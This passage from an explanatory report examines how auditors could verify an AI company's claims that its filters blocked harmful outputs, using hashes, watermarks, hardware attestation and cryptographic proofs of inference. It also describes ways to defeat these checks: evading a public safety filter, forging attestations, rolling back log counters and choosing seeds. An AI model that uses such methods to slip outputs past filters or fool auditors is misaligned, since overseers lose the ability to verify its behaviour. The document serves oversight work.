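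An exact match is the most reliable. Kamimura's GENERATE record can include a hash of the output, and anyone who finds an unaltered copy can compute the same hash. The GENERATE record is meant to work with C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a media file. If a website compresses an image, neither the hash nor the C2PA record matches the file any longer, and a screenshot loses the C2PA record. If a withheld output was recorded only as a commitment, the company also has to supply the random number before anyone can compare.

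A perceptual hash tolerates more changes to an image because it is a short code calculated from the image's appearance, so similar images have similar codes. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 21 ways of matching images, including PDQ, Meta's widely used perceptual hash. They altered product photographs in 35 ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 images, allowing one false match per 10 million comparisons. PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. The best method, a neural network trained to recognise copies, found 75.5%, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%.

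Compression and resizing had almost no effect on matching, but PDQ never ranked the original first when the researchers cropped an image to 70% of its width and height or rotated it by 15 degrees. Two neural networks ranked the original first for 91% and 98% of the cropped images. The best method identified only 18% of screenshots.

A false-match rate of one in 10 million comparisons can still be too high. If the example service's 60,000 withheld outputs were all images, comparing one found image with them would produce 0.006 false matches on average. Comparing it with 9,780,000 delivered images would produce about one. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that keeping false matches below 1% of searches in a collection of 10 million would require a rate one hundred times lower, which is too low for their experiment to test.

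An image generator may also give many users nearly the same picture. The benchmark had a similar problem with products that shared a design, such as phone cases with the same artwork. Treating these near-copies as different images required a stricter threshold, which cut PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 21.4%. A match with a withheld image therefore needs further checking before anyone accuses the company of releasing that image.

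People can also manipulate the search. Kazempourradi and colleagues prevented PDQ from recognising 56% of images by changing each pixel by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. Equally small changes made 87% of unrelated images match a chosen target under the method that had been best at finding edited copies. Someone could use such false matches to make it look as if a company had released an image it had withheld. The researchers also reconstructed recognisable thumbnails from the longer codes that neural networks produce, so an auditor should keep such codes for withheld images private.

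A watermark can let investigators find an output's log entry without searching by appearance. The company hides a number in the image when the model creates it, and investigators later read the number and look it up in the log. TrustMark, one of the watermarks in the benchmark, holds 61 bits, enough to give every request its own number. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, holds 16 bits, or 65,536 numbers, too few for the example service's 10,000,000 requests.

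For 5.9% to 15.3% of images without a watermark, depending on the TrustMark variant, TrustMark's detector reported one in at least one version of the image. Each false detection could produce a request number that isn't in the log, which would look like an omission. Checking 1,000 unmarked images could produce dozens of these false omissions. To filter them out, the company could use 24 of the watermark's 61 bits to number the month's requests and the other 37 for a check code whose key an auditor also holds. If false detections gave random bits, about one in 137 billion would pass the check.

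Watermarks also fail after some edits. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered TrustMark's number from 62% of altered copies, and combining TrustMark with the smaller of two commercially usable neural networks covered 69%. Both failed on large crops, screenshots and rotations of 15 degrees or more. A company that sends images through an unlogged server can also leave out the watermark. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. The Act does not prescribe a technique, so a compliant mark may not identify a log entry.

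The benchmark covers images, sound and video. Text is easier to disguise, because a user can reword a set of instructions without making them less dangerous. Much harmful content also never circulates publicly. Someone who obtains working malware may use it without posting it, so failing to find an output online is poor evidence that the company blocked it.

### Which statements this evidence supports

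| Outside evidence | Statement in the blocking claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| User receipts | The records are complete. | The people whose requests are missing, or their apps, have to check. |
| Auditors' prompts | The records are complete; no part was released. | The evidence covers only the auditors' own requests, and the company may recognise them. |
| Network taps | The records are complete; no part was released. | The evidence covers only the tapped cables. |
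| Computing totals | The records are complete. | Small omissions are lost in the margin of error. |
| Payment records | The request was genuine. | They cover only paying customers, and the company may be paying for some accounts. |
| Circulating content | It can refute the claims that no part was released and that the records are complete, but cannot confirm them. | Editing can defeat the match, and private content never turns up. |

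None of these sources can show that the filter ran and triggered a block, or that the model produced a harmful output that the filter then withheld. Both events happen on the company's servers, so evidence for them has to come from there.

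## Using hardware to show that the filter ran

Evidence from a company's own servers is more convincing if the company doesn't fully control them. A trusted execution environment limits that control by protecting the running program even from the machine's owner. Its hardware also signs statements, called attestations, about which program is running. Intel, AMD and Arm design processors with such environments, and Amazon offers one called Nitro Enclaves on the servers it rents out. If the example service ran its output filter in such an environment, a script that wrote "blocked" in the log while the filter was off could not produce matching signatures.

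### How attestation works

Attestation can cover a particular input and output as well as the program. For a blocked request to the example service, it could work like this:

1. The company publishes the source code of a program that contains the output filter.
2. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The program receives a prompt and the model's output, and orders a block.
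4. The program hashes the prompt, the output and the decision together, and passes the result to the hardware.
5. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and this second hash.
6. The auditor checks the signature with the hardware maker's public certificates, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and recomputes the second hash from the prompt and output that the company hands over.

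If all three checks succeed, the published program received this prompt and output and returned a decision to block. The company can store the signed document in its log with the WITHHELD record. As in any commitment, the second hash should include a long random number.

The auditor must be able to build exactly the same program from the published code. This can be difficult because many software tools insert dates or file locations that change the hash. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to services that relay requests to language models, points out that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. Somebody still has to read the code to check that.

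A reader of the code should check that the program controls whether an output is delivered. If the program only sent a score to an ordinary server, the company could ignore the score and deliver the output anyway, and the attestation would still be valid. The reader could also learn from the code whether the filter was blocking outputs or only monitoring them, which is unclear from Anthropic's published flag rate.

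To stop a company from reusing an old attestation, the auditor can send a new random number and require the hardware to include it in the signed document. If the document also includes the program's public key, the program can sign later records, and the auditor can use that key to link them to the attestation.

The auditor still has to trust whoever made the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on that trust, the design of the environment, and an up-to-date list of approved programs.

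### A public filter around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to show that a safety filter had run. It addresses the risk that a developer offers an AI agent online and claims to filter its replies, but skips or changes the filter. Users can't inspect the agent because the developer wants to keep its instructions secret.

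One solution puts a public program around the private agent. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through this wrapper, which applies the filter. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, so the measurement doesn't reveal anything about the agent. Each reply can come with an attestation that the user checks offline.

Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two filters, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and a fact-checking tool called Loki, and compared the average times with those on an ordinary server:

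| Task | Ordinary server | Nitro Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the reply (safety test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the reply (fact-check test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. At that production speed, one machine would need about five and a half hours a month to attest the example service's 200,000 blocks, or about 11 days to attest all 10,000,000 requests.

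The enclave cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of $0.0104. This ratio compares a server with enough memory for the enclave to one of Amazon's very small servers, so a chat service that already runs large servers would probably see a much smaller increase.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but the researchers didn't attack the hardware or try to get harmful text past an unmodified filter.

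Getting harmful text past the safety filter would not have been difficult. In a test on a collection of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of what it flagged was actually unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two figures, and a perfect filter would score 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

If this filter checked 100 unsafe replies, about 46 would still reach the user, each with a valid proof that the filter had run. A dishonest developer could get more through by studying the public filter and designing an agent to evade it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

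Their prototype also proves less about the filter than the name suggests. The wrapper sent the text to an outside service, OpenRouter, instead of running Llama Guard inside the enclave, and acted on the answer. The attestation therefore covers the wrapper's code but not the model that judged the text. In the version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram, the signed hash also left out the user's question, which an auditor of blocks would need to judge the reply.

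### What the company can still do elsewhere

An attested block proves that a particular program withheld a particular output, but not that nobody received that output. Suppose the example service's model runs on an ordinary server and passes a piece of malware to the attested filter, which blocks it. The ordinary server still has the malware and can send it to the user. Even if the company deletes that copy, it can run the same model on a second server, without a filter or attestation, and generate the malware again.

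The company also chooses what to submit to the filter. It could keep the 30,000 harmful images away from the filter, or write dangerous text itself and submit it as the model's work. The filter would block that text, and the hardware would sign an accurate record of the block, even though the model never wrote the text.

Running the model in an attested environment too would solve the problem of invented outputs, though not of invented prompts. The evidence improves as the company gives up control of more of the system:

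| What the company protects | What the attestation supports | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The filter | This program ordered a block on this text. | Invent the text, or release the model's original copy of it. |
| The filter and the model | This model produced the text, and this program ordered a block. | Release the text on its way to the filter, or run another copy of the model. |
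| The filter, the model and the connection between them | The text did not leave this system in readable form. | Run another copy of the model, or tamper with the hardware. |

### Outputs that only the filter can unlock

To protect the connection, the model can encrypt its outputs so that only the attested filter can read them. Such a system could handle a request in five steps:

1. The user's app checks the attestations and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machines can read it. It includes a public key for the reply.
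2. The model runs on an attested machine and encrypts its output with the filter's public key before the output leaves that machine.
3. The filter decrypts the output and judges it together with the prompt.
4. If the output is acceptable, the filter encrypts it with the user's key and sends it. Otherwise, the filter keeps it back.
5. In both cases, the filter signs a numbered record for the log.

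The company's other servers would carry only encrypted data, so an engineer who copied the traffic between the model and the filter could not read the outputs. The design could also improve the records of replies that are blocked partway through, because the filter sends the text and can count how many characters went out before the block.

All of this is useless if the company has a readable copy of the model's weights elsewhere. The company could keep the weights encrypted and have a key server give the key only to machines that attest to running the approved software. But a company that trained the model had readable weights at some point, and it can't prove that it deleted every copy. A company that runs another developer's model could make a stronger case if it only ever received encrypted weights. Nobody can confine the weights of a model that anyone can download.

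Numbering the records consecutively might not reveal a missing one, because the company could reset the count. A program loses its working memory when the machine restarts, so it has to save its count on a disk that the company controls. Suppose the company copies the disk when the count is 5,000,000, delivers some harmful images, deletes their records, and then restarts the program with the old copy. The program resumes at 5,000,001 and reuses the deleted numbers, so the log has no gap. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine and the program can still decrypt it.

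A hardware counter that can only go up would prevent this. So would an outside witness that keeps the latest number, as long as the program does not restart from a lower one. If the witness received the number once an hour, the company could still hide up to an hour's requests, or about 14,000. Users with receipts might reveal this, since two receipts for different requests would have the same number.

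Auditors also need an inventory of the machines. Each filter keeps its own count, so if auditors don't know about a machine, its missing records won't leave a gap in any other machine's count. The inventory should tie each machine to its keys, because an attestation identifies the software but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while diverting the data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

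### What outsiders can check at Apple

The nearest working model for this design is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple uses for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed it to protect users' privacy, not to prove that outputs were blocked, but it solves several of the same problems. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the user's device encrypts each request for specific servers only after they have attested to running software listed in a public, append-only log. The load balancers that direct traffic can't read the request.

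Apple promised to publish every version of the software that handles real requests, within 90 days of logging it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac

- list the releases and check that the log is consistent,
- download the software and run it in a simulated server,
- send requests to demonstration models,
- modify the software to look for weaknesses.

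Apple also released the source code of some important components, including those that create and check attestations. It offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an outside researcher used the simulated server to find a serious flaw in the program that prepares each machine. An attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrator rights and send some of the machine's data elsewhere. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. In the published source code, one function that should have checked the configuration was empty. Attestation alone would not have revealed the flaw, because a machine could truthfully attest that it was running the official software, which contained the flaw. An attested output filter could have similar faults, so outsiders need to be able to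 study the filter as well as verify its hash.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google machines in the system and promises to publish all the software there too. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google say that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. The expansion suggests that attestation is practical for large models, although Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

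Google was less open than Apple when it first released Private AI Compute. It relied on an outside auditor who had validated the design, and said it planned to let others verify more later. Users of such a service have to trust the auditor's conclusion, whereas users of Apple's system can also look for faults themselves.

Apple's inventory controls also include hardware checks. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing each machine, then inspects the machine again when it reaches the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), an audit report by Ernst & Young, covers the company's controls over preparing these machines from May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion to Google's data centres.

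An inventory like this lists the machines that belong to the system, but it can't show that the company has no others. The list is enough to protect privacy, because a user's device won't send data to an unlisted machine. When the company claims to have blocked harmful outputs, however, the main danger is an unlisted machine with a copy of the model, because a person who wants those outputs will willingly connect to it. An auditor would have to look for such machines by other means, such as network taps.

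The two purposes also differ in how much damage one compromised machine can do. Apple's devices encrypt each request for only a few servers, so an attacker who controls one server can read only a small share of users' requests. But one compromised server that holds a chat service's model could produce harmful outputs for anyone its operator chose.

Apple's system deletes users' data after each reply and has no general-purpose logging, so an auditor could not examine a withheld output later. The system does let certain predefined measurements leave the machine. A chat service could use the same approach to report how many outputs its filter blocked, and outsiders could read the published software to check what it counted. To let an auditor judge whether the blocked outputs were harmful, the company would have to keep at least some of them.

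### When the company owns the hardware

Researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025. Two of them, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot and must also control the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes.

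In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all current security updates, using equipment whose cost they put at under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup. The key let them sign false attestations for programs running without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. An AI company that did the same could produce signed blocks from a filter that had never run. In the encrypted design, it could present its own key as the filter's and read every output.

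The chip makers do not regard this as a fault they need to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

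Both makers expect whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines. This is a poor assumption when an AI company uses its own servers to prove its honesty, because the company can open the machines whenever it likes and already controls the operating system. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider and wants protection from hackers or other customers.

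Two more attacks appeared in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to make a server lose some of the data it was writing to memory, so that the processor read old data as if it were new. They compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, which keeps its contents secret but doesn't show whether a page is current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of just observing it.

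On TDX, Intel's current technology, DDRop lets attackers start their own program and have the hardware attest that it is a different, trusted one. An optional, stronger mode protects other customers' programs from some of the tampering, but attackers can still forge the attestation of their own program, which is all a company would need to do to pretend it ran its filter.

The other attack needs no added hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls the software that manages an AMD server can read protected programs and forge valid attestations. This is more worrying for outside auditors because sealing the machine or watching the server room would not prevent it.

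Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel plans to drop SGX, its older type of environment, after its next generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX. Moving to TDX won't be enough for auditors, because TEE.fail and DDRop can both forge TDX attestations.

A company could make its evidence more credible by running the filter on machines that somebody else owns. The developers in Jin and colleagues' scheme rent theirs from Amazon, so they have no physical access to them. Google, which runs its AI models in its own data centres, would have to rent from another provider. The provider would need to be independent enough to refuse the AI company access to the machines.

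If the company keeps its own machines, an auditor can insist on approving each processor and on sealing the servers in a place outsiders can inspect. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors and checks on where the machines are. Requiring attestations from two hardware makers would also help. Apple does this in Google's data centres for components that could leak users' data, so a forged Intel attestation alone should not be enough to pass.

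Even with imperfect hardware, forging an attestation is harder than editing a record before it reaches the log. Someone at the company has to deliberately break the server's protection, perhaps by installing a device that a technician or inspector could find. Cryptographic proofs of the filter's computation would not rely on the hardware, but they require far more computing.

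## Proving or repeating the filter's computation

A language model turns a prompt into text by doing a very large amount of arithmetic, and most filters work the same way. A company can attach a cryptographic proof to this calculation that lets an outsider confirm the result without redoing the calculation or trusting the chip that ran it. If the outsider has a copy of the model, running it again takes much less computation than producing a proof.

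### One proof for the text and one for the block

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, defines what a provider of language models should be able to prove about a reply:

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply and *W* the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The seed *r* is a number that determines the random choices in picking each word. *F* is the procedure that computes *y* from *W*, *x* and *r*. The provider publishes a commitment to *W* beforehand, so it can't quietly switch to another model.

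A company that claims to have withheld an output has to prove this twice, once for the model (*M*) and once for the filter (*G*):

withheld text = *M*(model's weights, prompt, seed)

decision = *G*(filter's weights, prompt, withheld text)

The first proof shows that the committed model generated the text, and the second shows that the committed filter returns a decision to block it. The auditor also checks that both proofs refer to the same text and that this text matches the commitment in the log's WITHHELD record.

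The filter needs its own commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a proof system for commercial chat services whose first version leaves out external classifiers, but a separate commitment could cover them. That commitment should include the filter's threshold, because otherwise the company could prove that a score is correct and then pick whichever threshold gives the decision it wants. If the company tightened its filter for a test and relaxed it afterwards, its proofs for the two periods would refer to different commitments, which would reveal the change.

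The company shouldn't choose the seed either. If it did, it could run a harmless prompt with thousands of seeds until the model happened to write something dangerous, and then report that text as withheld. Sable derives the seed partly from a random number supplied by the user. Solberg notes that a server could still refuse requests until it received a favorable seed.

A proof does not show when the computation was run. Song's proofs establish only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, and the provider may have produced that record later. The example service could therefore leave its filter off all month, run it on stored outputs when an auditor asked for proof, and prove every decision. To rule this out, the company would have to log each decision within seconds of the request. A later proof could then confirm that the logged decision was the one the filter gives.

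### How checking can take less work than computing

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*, and each matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, matching the width of the main model Solberg tested. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 5,120³, or about 134 billion, multiplications of single numbers.

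The auditor can instead wait until the company has committed to *C*, choose a random column of numbers *v*, and check whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*

This takes 3 × 5,120², or about 79 million, multiplications. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is about 1 in 2.1 billion for Sable's prime.

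Sable uses a more elaborate version of this idea, called sumcheck, in which the auditor never needs the full matrices. It draws its random numbers from much larger sets, and Solberg calculates that a false proof has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing on any one attempt.

### Why rounding gets in the way

These checks require exact equations between whole numbers. Ordinary AI models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

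A chip may change this order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same prompt can therefore produce different replies even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes the most likely token. If one token changes, every token after it can change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different replies.

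Rounding is less of a problem for a filter, which makes one decision per request. If the threshold is 0.5, it doesn't matter whether the score comes out as 0.940 or 0.941. But a score close to the threshold might come out as 0.5001 in live traffic, where the output is blocked, and as 0.4999 in the proof, where it is released. An honest company then couldn't prove its own decision.

### Sable's exact model

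Solberg avoids the rounding problem by replacing the floating-point model with one that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to prove the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32.5 billion parameters, for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. That costs about 6.4 cents if the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

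Proving took about 50 times as long as running the whole-number model and about 90 times as long as running a fast conventional version of the same model.

The whole-number model is also slightly worse than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. It scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

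That match rate is too low for a company to serve the original model and then prove the whole-number version's computation, so it has to serve the whole-number version. If each token matched independently with that probability, a ten-token reply would match completely 23% of the time, and a 100-token reply almost never. A filter's two versions would probably disagree less often, since a filter gives only one verdict, but someone would have to measure how much harmful text the whole-number filter misses.

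Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices, and the rule for when the model stops. Without the stopping rule, the beginning of a reply would also count as a valid reply. A company could then show its filter the harmless opening of a reply, prove that the filter had passed it, and deliver the rest.

The proof is not zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals more than the correctness of the calculation. The auditor must see the prompt and the whole reply, including any instructions the company added. Each proof also exposes a small random part of an encoded copy of the weights, and anyone who collects half of that copy can reconstruct all of them. Solberg calculates that this takes

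2²² × ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000 proofs

where 2²² is the number of pieces in each encoded column and 153 the number that one proof opens. If the example service proved its 200,000 blocks at an even rate, anyone who collected the proofs could reconstruct its weights in three days. With the filter's weights, attackers could search on their own computers for harmful text that it doesn't catch. Solberg therefore recommends Sable in its present form only for open models.

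### Proofs that hide the weights

A company with a closed model needs a zero-knowledge proof. zkLLM, an early system for language models from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, assuming every new token needs its own proof. Solberg's approach needs only one proof for the whole reply, because the model can process all the tokens of a completed reply in a single pass.

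Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a newer zero-knowledge system called FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. Anthropic's main concern is that a routing service or an attacker might substitute another model, but the same kind of proof could also support a company's claims about which outputs it blocked.

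Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one Nvidia H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds. Per chip, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

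The company first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, or about seven weeks of the example service's traffic.

The table uses Solberg's comparison of the three systems. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 32.5 billion | 16.2 billion |
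| Tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 24 × 1,024 |
| Chip | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 92.5 s | 223 s |
| Picoseconds per parameter and token | 30.2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Newer chips account for part of the improvement since zkLLM. The last two columns also aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve checks much less of each reply by default. Solberg explains that its standard proof covers a single token, the most likely one after a window of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete.

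A proof of one token may be nearly enough to verify a filter's decision, though it is poor evidence that a model wrote a whole text. Llama Guard, for instance, starts its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", so a proof of the first token it generates after reading the prompt and output could cover the decision. The prompt and output would both have to fit into the window, which holds about 750 words of English. A filter that compares a score with a threshold would need a proof of the score instead.

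The software is a prototype. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the program people run.

Song objects to any proof that uses a whole-number stand-in, because the stand-in can differ from the floating-point model that customers use. When the two differ, an honest provider can't produce some proofs, and the pattern of failures can reveal information about the hidden calculation. Song's system leaves the original model unchanged and checks a random selection of its steps, allowing for normal rounding errors.

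By default, the system checks 105 steps in each of three groups to detect cheating that affects at least half of the work. Each check has at least an even chance of hitting a wrong step, so the probability that cheating on that scale would escape all 105 checks in a group is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The system doesn't guarantee that it will detect cheating below that threshold, and Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That would be more than enough to turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one that the company could claim to have withheld. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and proofs then take about 6.6 times as much computation.

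Song's prototype is still slow. With 153 checks, it took 450 seconds to prove the output of a model with 600 million parameters, almost five times as long as Sable takes for a model about 50 times larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that provides less certainty. The provider commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and opens only those along randomly chosen paths through the calculation. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, but these spot checks can miss a change confined to a few steps.

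### What proofs would cost the example service

At Sable's price of 6.4 cents, proving one calculation of 4,096 tokens for each of the 200,000 blocked requests would cost $12,800. Proving one for each of the 10,000,000 requests would cost $640,000 a month and keep about 360 chips busy around the clock. Proving four sequences together would reduce the price to 4.4 cents each, or $440,000 for all requests, but the auditor would have to be allowed to see all four because the proof covers them jointly.

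These prices are for a calculation by a model with 32.5 billion parameters. A filter can be much smaller. If the cost fell in proportion to size, the bill would look like this:

| Size of the filter | 200,000 blocked requests | All 10,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 billion parameters | $12,800 | $640,000 |
| 8 billion | $3,200 | $158,000 |
| 1 billion | $390 | $20,000 |

The real savings would probably be smaller, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the model. Sable's proofs of a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token took about nine times as long per parameter as its proof of the 32.5-billion-parameter model.

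Proving only the filter's decisions would not show whether the model wrote the blocked text. The company needs the more expensive proof of the model only for the 60,000 outputs that the output filter withheld, which would add $3,840 for a model of the size Solberg tested and more for a larger one. Proofs of the filter's decisions on the 9,780,000 answered requests could show that the filter had passed every answer in the log.

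A filter may also depend on the main model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does. The probe's weighted sum of these numbers is easy to prove, but the company would also have to prove that the model produced them, which means proving much of the model's calculation for every request.

At 134.8 MiB each, proofs for the 200,000 blocks would also fill about 28 terabytes, and one processor core would take six weeks to check them. An auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of records, if the company had kept what it needed to produce them.

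### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights doesn't need a proof. The company hands over the prompt and the withheld text, and the auditor runs the same model or filter on them. Rerunning is cheaper than generating the text was, because the model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the difference at a factor of three to five. In Solberg's tests, a conventional version of Qwen2.5-32B processed 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds. At that speed, rechecking the 200,000 blocks would cost about $64, which is 1/200 of what proving them would cost.

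Rounding differences prevent the auditor from simply demanding an identical reply. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token departs from the expected one:

1. The auditor obtains the prompt, the text and the seed.
2. The auditor's copy of the model reads the text and gives every possible next token a score, *ℓ*, at each position.
3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random noise, *g*, that the company's system added to each score. The token with the highest total is the one the company should have produced.
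4. The auditor calculates how far the company's token falls short of that total.

With *T* for the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters, the shortfall is

*δ* = (*ℓ* + *Tg*) for the expected token − (*ℓ* + *Tg*) for the company's token

If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. The auditor averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with a limit set from earlier honest runs.

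More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a copy with its weights stored at lower precision (4 bits) with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random sample from the copy looked worse than a random sample from the original more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the auditor and the provider used different chips, the method had trouble detecting that one model's temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

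The false-alarm rate depends on where the auditor sets the limit, so an AUC alone doesn't give it. If the auditor accepted a 1% false-alarm rate and checked each of the 200,000 blocks separately, about 2,000 genuine records would look suspicious. Auditors should therefore examine a suspicious record more closely before accusing the company of inventing it.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, doesn't need the seed. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the auditor checks whether a rerun gives similar values. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses small changes, such as reduced precision, because it uses the same limit for all models. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected the 4-bit model after two tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999.

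Neither of these methods can show that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider can write anything, feed it to the model, record the internal values and get a perfect score. An AI company could do this with a recipe for poison and claim to have withheld it. If the company couldn't choose the seed, Token-DiFR should catch this, because the model would rarely produce the same words from that seed. For a filter that only reads and scores text, it doesn't matter whether the model wrote the text.

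The auditor needs the weights for all of these reruns, and customers of a closed service don't have them. The company might give a regulator its filter but not its main model, because the model is usually far more valuable. The regulator could then confirm that the filter blocks the withheld text, but not that the model produced it.

### Where the text went

Neither a proof nor a rerun shows who received the text, because *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) has no term for the recipient. If an engineer at the example service emailed a withheld piece of malware to the user who had requested it, the model would still have written the malware and the filter would still have ordered a block, so both proofs would pass and a rerun would give the same result. Proving the computation for all 10,000,000 logged requests would also miss the 30,000 harmful images, because the server that delivered them never logged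 them.

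## Drawing random samples from the company's records

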